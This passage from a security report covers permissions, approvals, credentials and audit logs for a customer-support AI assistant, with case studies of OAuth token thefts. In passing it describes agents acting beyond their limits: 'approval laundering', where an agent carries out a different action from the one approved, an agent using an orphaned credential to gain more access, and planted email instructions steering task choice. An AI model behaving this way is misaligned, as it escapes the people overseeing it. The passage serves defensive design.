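The right-hand column matters more than the overall accuracy, because a task fails if the server refuses any tool it needs. If each decision were independent, a task needing three tools would get all of them with probability 0.57³, or about 19%. El Helou and colleagues report a combined false refusal rate of 78% for such tasks, close to what that calculation implies. On Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks name the required actions more explicitly, the matcher approved 86% of the needed tools for three-tool tasks. Moving a visit takes at least five calls, and customers seldom name the systems involved. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, but the chance of a false refusal would still grow with each step.

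A good evaluation of such a system therefore measures false refusals, the burden on users and delay as well as blocked attacks, as Surapani and colleagues recommend in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). They note that the field has no agreed criteria yet.

MiniScope, Progent and the matching server are all designed for trusted requests. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, assume that the user's instructions are legitimate. At the support mailbox, the request comes from a stranger, and a policy derived from the sender's email would permit whatever she asked for. The example company would have to define the tasks itself. It could write a short list, such as moving a visit, correcting a phone number or answering a question about opening hours, and attach a fixed set of permissions to each. The model would choose a task from the list, and ordinary software would apply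 the permissions. A hostile email might cause the model to choose the wrong task, but it couldn't add a new one to the list.

### Approval as a one-time grant

When a person approves an action, the company adds a single-use permission to the assistant's grant. This comes closest to satisfying all the readings of least privilege at once, since the permission covers a single task and ends with it. It also requires someone's attention each time.

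*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to ration that attention. Fixed rules first block dangerous actions, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The rules classify actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it, much as the six agencies recommend.

By that test, deleting records, exporting them in bulk and sending mail outside the company should all require approval. The example company can leave the first two out of the assistant's grant, because the assistant doesn't need them to move visits. Sending mail is harder to restrict, because nearly every task ends with a reply. The company could allow a reply automatically when it goes to the confirmed sender and uses a template filled in with only a ticket number and a time. A clerk would have to approve any message with a new recipient, an attachment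 or free text.

As with overnight approvals, the number of prompts matters. Suppose each of the 100 daily messages leads to three changes: a ticket, an update in the CRM or calendar, and a reply. Approving every change would take 300 prompts a day. If ten of the messages ask to move a visit, and the clerk approves only those, with one prompt covering both the booking and the reply, there are ten prompts a day.

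Two studies suggest that frequent approval prompts weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with files and finds that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Both studies mainly concern technical users, who probably see far more prompts than a support clerk would but should also understand them better.

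Vendors have responded by asking users for approval less often. Michael and Roesner, in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), find that the main alternative to user approval in commercial agents is a language model that reviews actions, and that users may have little or no control over that model. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. This suits arranging a visit, because the ticket, the booking and the reply belong together.

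MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail requests gives a rough idea of how often users would still have to confirm them: between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on how cautious the users were. Each approval covered a whole scope, which reduced the number of confirmations but granted more access each time.

A clerk also needs the right information to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action itself. If the assistant has copied another customer's address into a ticket and then into a reply, Nora Pell can't tell that the address is wrong unless the prompt also shows where it came from. For a booking, the prompt should show the old and new times and whether the change displaces anyone else's visit.

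An approval has to apply to exactly what the clerk saw. The same paper cites research on "approval laundering", where the agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved. A gateway can prevent this by storing the approved recipient, text and time slot and refusing any call that differs.

Limiting an approval to one use is also harder than it sounds. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item whose request times out. The purchase may have gone through, so trying again could buy a second item. Likewise, an assistant that repeats a booking after a timeout could reserve two slots under one approval. The usual remedy is to give the action an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the calendar can detect the repeat. But Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, for example by choosing another slot,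 which would make the repeat look like a new action. The gateway therefore has to tie the identifier to Nora's approval and block further bookings under it until someone has checked whether the first one succeeded.

Some permission systems use past approvals to predict which actions a user will allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. If Nora approves 200 replies in a row without changing one, the assistant may be writing good replies, or she may have stopped reading them. Before the company drops the approval step, it could have a second clerk reread a sample of the replies.

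## Credentials and ownership from creation to removal

The limits on the assistant's grant are set at a particular time, but the assistant may run for years while staff leave, the vendor replaces the model and colleagues ask for more features. Keeping the account in order over that time takes ordinary administration, starting before the account exists.

### One account from request to removal

At the example company, Martin Hale, who manages the support desk, submits the request. He has to state the assistant's purpose precisely enough for someone else to refuse permissions it doesn't need. For example, "Answer mail sent to the support address, open tickets for it and move technicians' visits" gives no reason to open the HR project, whereas "Improve customer service" would justify access to almost anything.

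Hale also becomes the account's owner, so he answers for each permission it holds and decides when the company no longer needs it. He probably can't change settings in the mail system, so the company also names Ines Duarte, an IT administrator, who can switch the account off. If one of them leaves, the other still knows about the account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in written policy. A firm of 400 people can start by recording both names.

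The head of IT approves the request and sets an end date. The approver should be someone other than Hale, because the approver's job is to compare the purpose with the permissions and ask what each permission is for.

Duarte then creates the account and issues its credentials. The agencies want every agent to have unique keys or certificates, and warn that attackers can steal secrets that organisations never change, share between agents or protect poorly. NIST also points out a risk with the Model Context Protocol, under which an agent can pause a task to ask the user for more information, which could include a password. The protocol warns against this. Staff at the example company should know that the assistant never needs to ask for a password.

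Someone also has to know where every copy of a credential is. According to NIST, keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, text notes and logs. A vendor that runs the assistant on its own servers may hold copies too.

Every three months, Hale confirms he is still the owner and gives up permissions the assistant has not used. Any request for wider access goes back to the head of IT. If something looks wrong, Duarte suspends the account, which blocks it but keeps its settings so she can restore it. The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

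The company keeps the results in one record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `email-assistant` |
| Purpose | Answer mail sent to the support address, open tickets for it, move technicians' visits, correct phone numbers |
| Outside its purpose | Bulk export, deleting records, HR and IT tickets, mail from any other address |
| Owner | Martin Hale, support manager |
| Can switch it off | Ines Duarte, IT administrator, or the IT manager on call |
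| Approval | Head of IT, 2 March 2026, valid until 1 March 2027 |
| Supplier and model | Vendor, model and version; last changed 9 June 2026 |
| Whose authority it uses | Its own overnight; the clerk's during office hours, with the assistant named as the actor |
| Mail | Read and send, support mailbox only |
| Ticketing | View, create and comment, support project only |
| CRM | Read selected contact fields, edit the phone number |
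| Calendar | Free/busy times of ten technicians, write access to the visits calendar |
| Credentials | One private key in the company's key store; access tokens valid for ten minutes; one CRM refresh token, held by the vendor, valid for 30 days |
| Accepted source addresses | The vendor's two published ranges |
| Connectors added since approval | Calendar, 14 September 2026, approved by the head of IT |
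| Reviews | Last on 1 October 2026, next on 4 January 2027 |
| Removal | Written steps, with the date of the last rehearsal |

An account with an end date closes unless somebody renews it. If Hale misses a reminder, support mail could go unanswered. The company can reduce that risk by warning both him and Duarte a month ahead, and by suspending the account on the end date instead of deleting it.

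### Three breaches and the stages that failed

Between August 2025 and June 2026, attackers used tokens stolen from three software vendors to reach other companies' data. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), analysts at Google, described the first case in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Vercel (2026), which hosts other companies' websites, published its own bulletin on the second. The third began at Klue, which sells market intelligence software, and Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes its early days.

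| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product that held the tokens | AI chat agent for sales teams | AI office suite | Market intelligence platform |
| Stage that failed | Storage at the vendor; removal at one customer | Approval | Removal |
| When attackers used the access | 8 to 18 August 2025 | March and April 2026 | From 11 June 2026 |
| Known reach | Salesforce data at possibly more than 700 organisations; a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes | Stored settings of a limited group of Vercel's customers | CRM data of several customers, including Huntress and LastPass |
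| Main response | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all Drift tokens on 20 August | Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and closed the case on 16 October | Klue revoked tokens; Salesforce cut the connection by 17 June |

### Adding a connector is a new access decision

The example company needs a firm rule that connecting the assistant to another system, or widening an existing connection, requires the same request, approval and entry in the record as creating the original account.

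An assistant with r sources and w outputs has r × w data flows. Adding a connector that both reads and writes raises this to (r + 1)(w + 1), an increase of r + w + 1. At stage four, the assistant has four sources and four outputs, so connecting it to the company's chat service would add nine flows, for a total of 25. The clerks may want only one of the nine, an alert in the chat when a ticket is urgent. If the approver allows posting but refuses reading, the connector adds four flows.

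The agencies describe a hypothetical company that skips this step. Its agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information, and the company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without thoroughly reviewing its permissions. An attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on authorisation decisions it stored at start-up, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. This report's example company also adds a scheduling component at stage four.

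At Vercel, an employee made this kind of decision alone. Context.ai released a consumer office suite in June 2025 with AI agents that could act in a user's other applications, according to its *Security Update* (2026). At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so it had no purchase to review.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the theft to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Attackers used the stolen credentials to enter Context.ai's cloud servers and copy its users' OAuth tokens. One token gave them access to the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. Vercel says the attackers then reached the employee's Vercel account and some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a website reads when it runs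 and often include database passwords and API keys. The attackers could read any variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, and Trend Micro notes that this marking was off by default.

Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike and shut the servers down. It learned of the token theft only in April, partly from Vercel. The shutdown had no effect on the copied tokens, because it was Google that accepted them.

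Context.ai says Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Context.ai has an interest in saying this because it lost the tokens, but companies can control those settings. Administrators of Google Workspace and Microsoft Entra ID can stop staff from approving outside applications, or require a review first. If the example company does neither, its rule about connectors has no technical enforcement. Trend Micro recommends that companies treat every approved application as a vendor with lasting access to their data, review and reapprove it at intervals, and watch for unusual use.

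Reviews slow people down, and some will avoid them. NIST observes that for consumers the secure path also has to be the easy one, or they will keep sharing their passwords with agents. A technician who wants his meeting notes typed up would probably also take the easier path. A short list of products the company has already reviewed would let him connect one the same day.

### Credentials that outlive their purpose

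Klue built a prototype that connected its product to another company's and later abandoned it, but the credential made for the prototype still worked. Datadog Security Labs, citing the security company Huntress, reports that Klue never decommissioned the credential. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that Klue called it a legacy credential of an integration service. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a warning from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, describes it as a service-account credential. Under either description, it was a non-human identity that still had access after it was no longer needed.

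On 11 June 2026, attackers used it to enter Klue's servers, according to Help Net Security. They installed code that collected the tokens Klue's customers had used to connect Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and other services. They then used those tokens to copy data from the customers' CRM systems.

Klue removed the code and sent customers a general alert on 13 June that did not identify who had lost data. Staff at Huntress, which lost business contacts and price quotes, began receiving extortion emails on 16 June. The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach* reports that the password manager LastPass lost customers' names, addresses and support conversations, but not their password vaults.

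In June, Klue's chief executive promised stronger credential management. Smith reports in *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* that Klue later restricted its software build system to approved automated actions. This makes it harder to put hostile code on the servers, but it does not find old credentials. Finding them requires a list of credentials and someone to review it.

Zscaler, a security company, lost data in the Drift attack even though it had a plan for retiring its old token. It had stopped using Drift in July 2025 for reasons unrelated to security. In CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, explains that the company planned to retire the token by the end of August. Zscaler had chosen the delay to make sure that nothing still used the token. The attackers used it in mid-August.

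Revoking the token in July would have shown Zscaler just as well whether anything still needed Drift. Any forgotten process that did would have failed, and an administrator could have approved the connection again. This is a practical reason to suspend first and delete later.

Leftover credentials can cause trouble even without an outside attacker. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an orphaned credential while looking for a way to finish its task, and use it to gain more access.

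When the example company replaces its assistant, Duarte could remove the old one in this order:

1. Disable the account in all four systems and wait two weeks for complaints.
2. Revoke the refresh token at the CRM's authorisation server, and ask the vendor to confirm that it has deleted its copy.
3. Change any secret that the assistant's software could read and that other programs also use.
4. Delete the accounts, the private key, the calendar shares and the entry in the list of accepted addresses.
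5. Try the old credentials and check that every system refuses them.
6. Enter the date in the record and keep the record.

The third step has to come before the assistant's configuration disappears, because Duarte will use the configuration to find out which secrets the assistant could read. Vercel similarly advised its customers to replace their secrets before deleting a project or account, because a stolen database password still opens the database after the deletion.

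### Why a stolen token needs no login

Nora Pell signs in once, with her password and a code from her phone. After that, the CRM checks the token that comes with each request. If it is a bearer token, the CRM does not check who sent it, so a thief who copies the token and sends it from another country passes the same checks as the assistant. The CRM does not ask the thief for a password or code, because the token is evidence that somebody has already supplied them.

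A stolen refresh token is worse than a stolen access token, because the thief can exchange it for new access tokens until it expires or somebody revokes it. The authorisation server usually also requires a secret that belongs to the software, but the vendor needs both, so an attacker inside its systems may find both. Trend Micro points out that OAuth tokens survive a password change, so changing the password, the usual first response to a suspected break-in, can leave the thief connected.

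According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, which reports the company's findings, the attackers in the Drift case had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores program code, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. Salesforce accepted them as Drift, so they did not need to exploit a flaw in it.

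Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift on its website, reconstructed what followed in its own Salesforce data. The attackers first logged in on 12 August. On 14 August they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handled support cases, and looked up Salesforce's request limits. They returned on 16 August to count the cases. At 11:11:56 on 17 August they started a bulk export of the text of those cases, which finished in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and then deleted the export job. Cloudflare could still work out what had happened from the remaining logs.

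Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials, since they searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to AWS and to Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, because customers had pasted them into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. The example company's support mailbox may contain passwords for the same reason, so a thief with the assistant's token could get those as well as customer records.

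Austin Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, though not all of them had data stolen. CyberScoop describes the 700 as targets and counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly disclosed being affected. The identity company Okta was targeted but lost nothing.

The attack on mailboxes was much smaller. On 9 August, the attackers used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues stress that the attackers could not have opened any others, because each token covered only a mailbox that its user had connected. If the attackers had taken a service account's key with domain-wide delegation for mail, they could have read every mailbox in the customer's company.

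### How each countermeasure works

**Short lifetimes.** A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in an old log. It protects less against a thief who acts quickly, since the export from Cloudflare took well under ten minutes. Its main effect is to make the thief obtain another token once the first expires.

Refresh tokens need different treatment because they are long-lived. The authorisation server can replace the refresh token at every use and cancel the old one. If a thief and the assistant both hold a copy, whoever uses it second presents a cancelled token, and the server can then end the whole grant. This would expose the theft almost at once if the assistant checks mail every few minutes. But if nobody uses the connection any more, as with Zscaler's connection to Drift, nobody presents the cancelled token and the thief can keep renewing access.

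Companies also replace long-lived secrets on a schedule. Cloudflare now does this weekly for the services connected to its Salesforce. The attackers first logged in there about 4.54 days before the export. Weekly replacement, if timed at random, would have had about a 65% chance (4.54 ÷ 7) of changing the secret between the login and the export. That would have interrupted the attackers only if they could not steal the new secret as well.

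**Tokens bound to a key.** Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, is an addition to OAuth that makes a copied token useless by itself:

1. The assistant's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a short statement signed with the private key. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
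3. With every request to the CRM, the software signs a new statement that contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a number it uses only once and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The CRM checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

A thief who has only the token fails at step four. Copying a signed statement does not help much, because each is valid for only one request at one time.

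Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says that DPoP prevents the replay of stolen tokens, the central problem in the Drift attack. Okta sells products that support DPoP. The claim is sound if the attackers took only the tokens, but Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got them. If the private keys were stored in the same place, the attackers could have copied both. Software can prevent this by keeping the key in hardware or in a key service that signs statements without releasing the key. The authorisation server and the receiving system also have to support DPoP, so the example company can't add it to a CRM that lacks it.

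**Workload identity without stored secrets.** A program can also prove its identity through the platform that runs it. The platform issues each program it starts a short-lived certificate or signed token containing the program's name. The authorisation server accepts the platform's signature and exchanges the certificate or token for an access token. SPIFFE, one of the standards that NIST recommends building on, works this way. No administrator copies a key into a configuration file, so no key is left there afterwards. If Klue had given its prototype such an identity, the credential would have expired soon after the prototype stopped running.

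This suits an assistant that the company runs itself and systems that accept such proofs. If a vendor runs the assistant, the CRM has to trust the vendor's platform. Many business systems still accept only a refresh token, a fixed key or a password.

A broker, such as MiniScope, is a separate program that holds the credentials and either makes calls for the assistant or gives it short-lived tokens. Text planted in an email can't make the language model reveal a refresh token, because the model never receives one. Duarte can also cut off the assistant's access to all four systems in one place.

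A broker also concentrates risk. Drift and Klue were in effect brokers for all their customers, so a single break-in at either one exposed many companies' data. A broker run by the example company would hold the credentials for four systems and attract fewer attackers, but the company might protect it less well than a specialist would.

**Limits on source addresses.** The receiving system can keep a list of allowed network addresses for each connection and refuse even a valid token that arrives from anywhere else. Okta had done this for its Drift connection, and it found that a short burst of attempts to use the token from other addresses had all failed.

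According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, a vendor's connections can be restricted to known addresses only if the vendor publishes the range its software connects from and the receiving system supports the restriction. Attackers abused the Salesforce connections of both Salesloft's Drift and Gainsight in 2025, and both vendors had published their ranges. Salesforce supports the restriction, but Okta complains that many online services do not. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the set-up takes days or weeks of testing, which would explain why many of Drift's customers had not done it.

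The list also has to be narrow. Drift ran on AWS, and Larsen and colleagues include an AWS address among those the attackers used. A customer that accepted all AWS addresses would have let that one in.

These measures work well against someone who has copied a token and much less well against someone who controls the vendor's servers.

| Countermeasure | Thief has a copied access token | Thief can run code on the vendor's servers |
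|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Token works until it expires | Thief collects each new token |
| Token bound to a key | Receiving system refuses it | Thief uses the key where it is |
| Workload identity | Token works until it expires | Platform may issue credentials to the thief's code |
| Broker run by the company | Token works until it expires | Thief can ask the broker for whatever the assistant may ask for |
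| Source addresses | Receiving system refuses it from elsewhere | Receiving system accepts it |

Klue's attackers could run code on its servers. Against attackers like these, a company that has granted a vendor access depends on how narrow that access is and how quickly someone revokes it. In the Drift attack, 12 days passed between the first known thefts and the revocation. Cloudflare learned of the attack three days after the revocation, six days after the attackers exported its data.

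A customer can suspend a connection before the vendor names the victims. If Klue's general alert had reached the example company, Duarte could have suspended the connection that day and restored it a week later, which would have meant some manual work. One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key, nine days before Vercel disclosed its breach. He said he had stored that key only at Vercel. This is a single report, and Trend Micro treats it as such, but it gives the company a reason to have these notices sent to a mailbox that Duarte reads.

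Okta supports IPSIE, a proposed set of standards under which connected services would share alerts about compromised accounts and revoke tokens. In September 2025, Okta was still urging customers to ask their vendors for this.

### What the agencies and NIST advise, and what a registry can record

The agencies ask for more than most small firms can do at once. They want organisations to replace static secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also want agents to present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Agents and services should authenticate each other through mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection show a certificate. An agent should also be able to prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

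For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which are created only when needed. The example company already has something close to this, because the permission to send a free-text reply exists only after Nora approves it.

NIST accepts that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, but argues that a better option already exists: short-lived tokens with narrow scopes that only one system accepts. It also notes that companies often run short-lived agents without giving them short-lived credentials. If an assistant runs all year, its credentials should last only as long as each task. For example, a token for moving one visit can expire once the visit has been moved.

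Both bodies favour a registry, a central list of agents and their credentials. The agencies recommend tying each listed identity to an authorised role, regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key not listed. NIST reports that many vendors are building registries that can issue credentials, delegate rights and manage policy. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID records a human sponsor for each agent identity.

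A vendor's registry covers the accounts in that vendor's directory. If the example company used Microsoft's, the assistant's mail permissions would be within its view, but a user record in Salesforce with its own password might not be. A personal grant like the one at Vercel would not appear in a list of agents unless somebody entered it. NIST adds that agents on employees' own computers make it hard to keep a central list at all. The company therefore needs its own record, and Duarte has to compare it with what each of the four systems reports. Her first comparison might turn up the following:

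| System | Account or grant that works today | In the record | What Duarte does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | The assistant's service principal | Yes | Checks its mailbox limit |
| Mail | A note-taking app that one technician connected | No | Revokes it and invites him to request it |
| Ticketing | The assistant's account | Yes | Nothing |
| Ticketing | An API key that a former contractor made | No | Disables it and waits for something to break |
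| CRM | The assistant's user record | Yes | Checks which fields it can edit |
| CRM | A second user record from the stage-three trial | No | Disables it, then deletes it |
| Calendar | The assistant's access to the visits calendar | Yes | Nothing |

Automatically refusing every unregistered key, as the agencies recommend, would require a gateway or a check in each system. Without these, the company can let only administrators create accounts and approve applications, and can frequently compare the credentials in each system with the register. If an unregistered credential appears at a random time, it will work for an average of 45 days before a comparison run every 90 days finds it, or three and a half days if a script runs the comparison weekly.

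## Logging what the assistant did, for whom and because of which message

Comparing each system with the register finds accounts that should not exist, but it doesn't show what a registered account has done. Suppose the customer from the worked example phones on Thursday 3 December 2026 because no technician has come. Her visit is in the calendar for the following Wednesday, and she says she never asked anyone to move it. Martin Hale, who owns the assistant's account, has to find out who moved the visit, for whom, and because of which message.

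Attribution links an action to the party that carried it out and the party it was carried out for. Authentication establishes only that a request came with a valid credential. If the assistant had used Nora Pell's refresh token to move the visit at 3 a.m., authentication would have succeeded, but attributing the move to Nora would have been wrong.

Non-repudiation is proof of an action that the actor cannot later deny. It usually rests on a digital signature made with a key that only the actor holds. Here, the customer denies writing the email, Nora might deny approving the new time, and the vendor might deny that its software chose that time. A log that Ines Duarte, the administrator, could have edited will not settle any of these disputes, even if every line in it is accurate.

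Booth and colleagues asked industry how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation. They posed both as open questions, but a company can largely address them through the identity it chooses for the assistant and the fields it records.

### One email in four logs

On Tuesday 1 December, Nora asks the assistant to deal with the customer's message, which it does between 09:56 and 10:00. During those minutes, a separate import program corrects a phone number in the CRM, and Nora opens another customer's record herself. The actions are the same under three ways of signing in, but the logs show different names.

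| Time | Log | Entry | Shared service account | Impersonating Nora | Own identity, acting for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:56:02 | Mail | Read message 7731 | `svc-integration` | `nora.pell` | `email-assistant` for `nora.pell` |
| 09:56:10 | Ticketing | Created ticket 4821 | `svc-integration` | `nora.pell` | `email-assistant` for `nora.pell` |
| 09:56:14 | CRM | Read contact 20418 | `svc-integration` | `nora.pell` | `email-assistant` for `nora.pell` |
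| 09:56:20 | Calendar | Read ten technicians' free times | `svc-integration` | `nora.pell` | `email-assistant` for `nora.pell` |
| 09:57:03 | CRM | Import program changed contact 31002 | `svc-integration` | `order-import` | `order-import` |
| 09:57:30 | CRM | Nora read contact 18850 | `nora.pell` | `nora.pell` | `nora.pell` |
| 09:59:05 | Calendar | Moved visit 3187 to 9 December | `svc-integration` | `nora.pell` | `email-assistant` for `nora.pell` |
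| 09:59:07 | Mail | Sent reply from the support address | `svc-integration` | `nora.pell` | `email-assistant` for `nora.pell` |

With the shared account, the import program's change looks like the assistant's work. With impersonation, the contact Nora opened looks the same as the one the assistant opened. Only the last column distinguishes all three actors, and it requires tokens that carry the `act` claim and systems that copy the claim into their logs.

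| Question | Shared service account | Impersonating Nora | Own identity, acting for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person or a program act? | A program | Cannot tell | A program |
| Which program? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | The assistant |
| For whom? | Cannot tell | Nora, even if she asked for nothing | Nora |
| Which entries belong to one task? | Guess from the times | Guess from the times | Guess from the times |
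| Which message started it, and who approved it? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

If the assistant signs in with Nora's password, its actions are indistinguishable from hers in every downstream log. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) makes this claim about any action an agent takes under a person's credential, which is too strong for some other forms of impersonation. Google's *Gmail log events* lists the name of the application that acted, its OAuth client ID and whether it was impersonating a user, so an administrator can use those fields to tell the assistant from Nora.

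An administrator who looks only at the user's name in a log can still mistake a service's actions for that user's. Afi, which sells backups for Google Workspace, has to impersonate a user for everything it does there, and it regularly surveys a customer's accounts and data as one of the customer's super administrators. A search by name would make that super administrator seem unusually busy.

### What to write down for each action

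The last two rows of the comparison have the same answer in every column because no choice of identity can supply it. The CRM never receives the customer's email, so its log cannot refer to the email unless the assistant's software passes on a reference. The company therefore needs a record of its own. For the calendar change it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | `email-assistant`; vendor's release number; model name and version |
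| Person represented | `nora.pell` |
| Triggering message | Message 7731, received 09:52; sender confirmed at 09:54 by a code sent to the phone number in contact 20418 |
| Other material read for the task | Ticket 4821, contact 20418, free times of ten technicians |
| Task identifier | `task-1201-0093`, step 5 |
| Action and target | Move visit 3187 from 3 December, 14:00, to 9 December, 10:00 |
| Policy decision | Allowed with approval, under the rule for moving visits, version 12 |
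| Approval | `nora.pell`, 09:58:40, for this time slot and this reply |
| Result | Calendar accepted the change at 09:59:05 |
| How to undo | Move visit 3187 back to 3 December, 14:00, if the technician is still free; then write to the customer |

With this entry, Hale can tell the customer that a message came from her address and that somebody entered a code sent to her phone, but he can't prove that she was the one holding the phone.

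Ordinary software has to write the record, because a model could leave out a step or misdescribe it. The gateway or broker that holds the credentials is the natural place to do this, since every request passes through it. It can write one line before it sends a request and another when the answer arrives. If the calendar times out, a request with no logged answer shows Nora which booking she needs to check.

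The gateway needs several methods to link actions in four systems to one task identifier. It creates the identifier before the model reads the message and can write it into a field of the ticket and the description of the calendar entry. A CRM lookup changes no record that could hold the identifier, so the gateway has to store the time and request number instead. Microsoft Graph makes this easier because a program can send an identifier with each call, and Microsoft stores it in the Graph log. The gateway can generate one for every call and record it with the task.

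The policy version matters because the company will change its rules. Oswal and Cadeddu found that once a customer can redefine an action, an old log entry that gives only the action's name no longer shows what the action meant at the time. They keep every definition unchanged under a version number, and each entry refers to the version then in force.

Undo information has to be recorded before the change overwrites the old value. It also goes out of date, because by 3 December the technician may have accepted another job at 14:00, and then no one can restore the old appointment without moving somebody else's. The reply has no undo entry and can only be corrected by sending another message.

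The company should also log refused actions, because an attempt to open another customer's record may be the earliest sign of planted instructions. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that an agent often retries a refused action, so a log with one line per attempt could fill up. Their system keeps a single row for each unrecognised type of action and stores the names of its parameters but not their values. This keeps the log small but doesn't record which message led to the attempt. The example company could log the first refusal in each task in full and only count the rest.

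If each of the 100 daily messages leads to six actions, the log grows by 600 entries a day, or 219,000 a year. At two kilobytes each, a year's entries take up less than half a gigabyte.

### Why reads belong in the log

Four of the assistant's six actions read something or created a ticket, and a log of only the changes to existing records would contain just the moved visit. Logging reads matters because a leak begins with one. The attackers who used Drift's tokens mostly copied data and altered nothing, and Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft because Salesforce had recorded the attackers' queries.

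Logging reads also helps a company determine how far a breach extended. Microsoft advises companies investigating a compromised mailbox to assume that the intruder took more than the visible traces suggest, and notes that a company may face fines unless it can prove that sensitive data was not exposed. A log of reads might let the example company warn only the 40 customers whose messages had been opened, when it would otherwise have to warn everyone who had ever written to the support address.

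A log of reads can also reveal the intrusion itself. Office 365 IT Pros (2023) quotes a CISA report on how a US federal agency noticed the hackers known as Storm-0558. The agency logged each time a program opened mail and had a list of the application identifiers it expected to see, so an unfamiliar one stood out. The log would have been much less useful without that list. For an assistant, the register serves as the list.

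### The logs that Microsoft, Google and Salesforce keep

Exchange Online records the identifier of each message that a program opens. According to the May 2026 documentation, it groups messages opened within two minutes into one record and drops repeat openings of the same message within an hour, unless a detail such as the network address or session differs. So if the assistant worked on three customers' messages at 09:56, the record would list all three without separating the tasks. A thief reading the same message from another network address would still produce a new record.

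Microsoft turns this logging on by default for users with its E3 or E5 licences. A shared mailbox often has no licence of its own, so Duarte should open a message there with the assistant's credential and check that the event appears.

Graph activity logs record every request that reaches Microsoft Graph, with the application, user, scopes, address and outcome. They are off until an administrator sets them up, which requires an Entra ID P1 or P2 licence and paid storage. Microsoft estimates 14 gigabytes a month for 1,000 users, or about six for the example company. Events usually arrive within 30 minutes but sometimes take two hours. The log has no column for the body of a request, so it would show that the assistant changed a calendar entry but not the new time.

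Graeber, of the security company Red Canary, staged an incident to test how these logs fit together. In Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an agent sends an outsider an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" on behalf of a signed-in user. The evidence is spread over three logs:

1. The Exchange entry names the agent, the user, the recipient and the subject. Its network address belongs to Microsoft and does not reveal where the request began.
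2. The Graph entry, which shares a request identifier and a token identifier with the Exchange entry, has the true address and the agent's scopes.
3. The sign-in entry for the same token has the agent's display name and shows when it obtained the token.

No field records that the agent was acting for the user. Graeber inferred it from two other fields together, after reproducing each kind of sign-in to see what traces it left. The user's mailbox might not have helped, because the request had turned off saving a copy to the Sent folder. The joined record is good evidence of who sent what and when, but it does not show why the agent sent the invoice.

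According to the Microsoft documentation, these logs label an ordinary service principal as `notAgentic`, so filtering the sign-in log for agents would miss an assistant that uses one instead of an agent identity.

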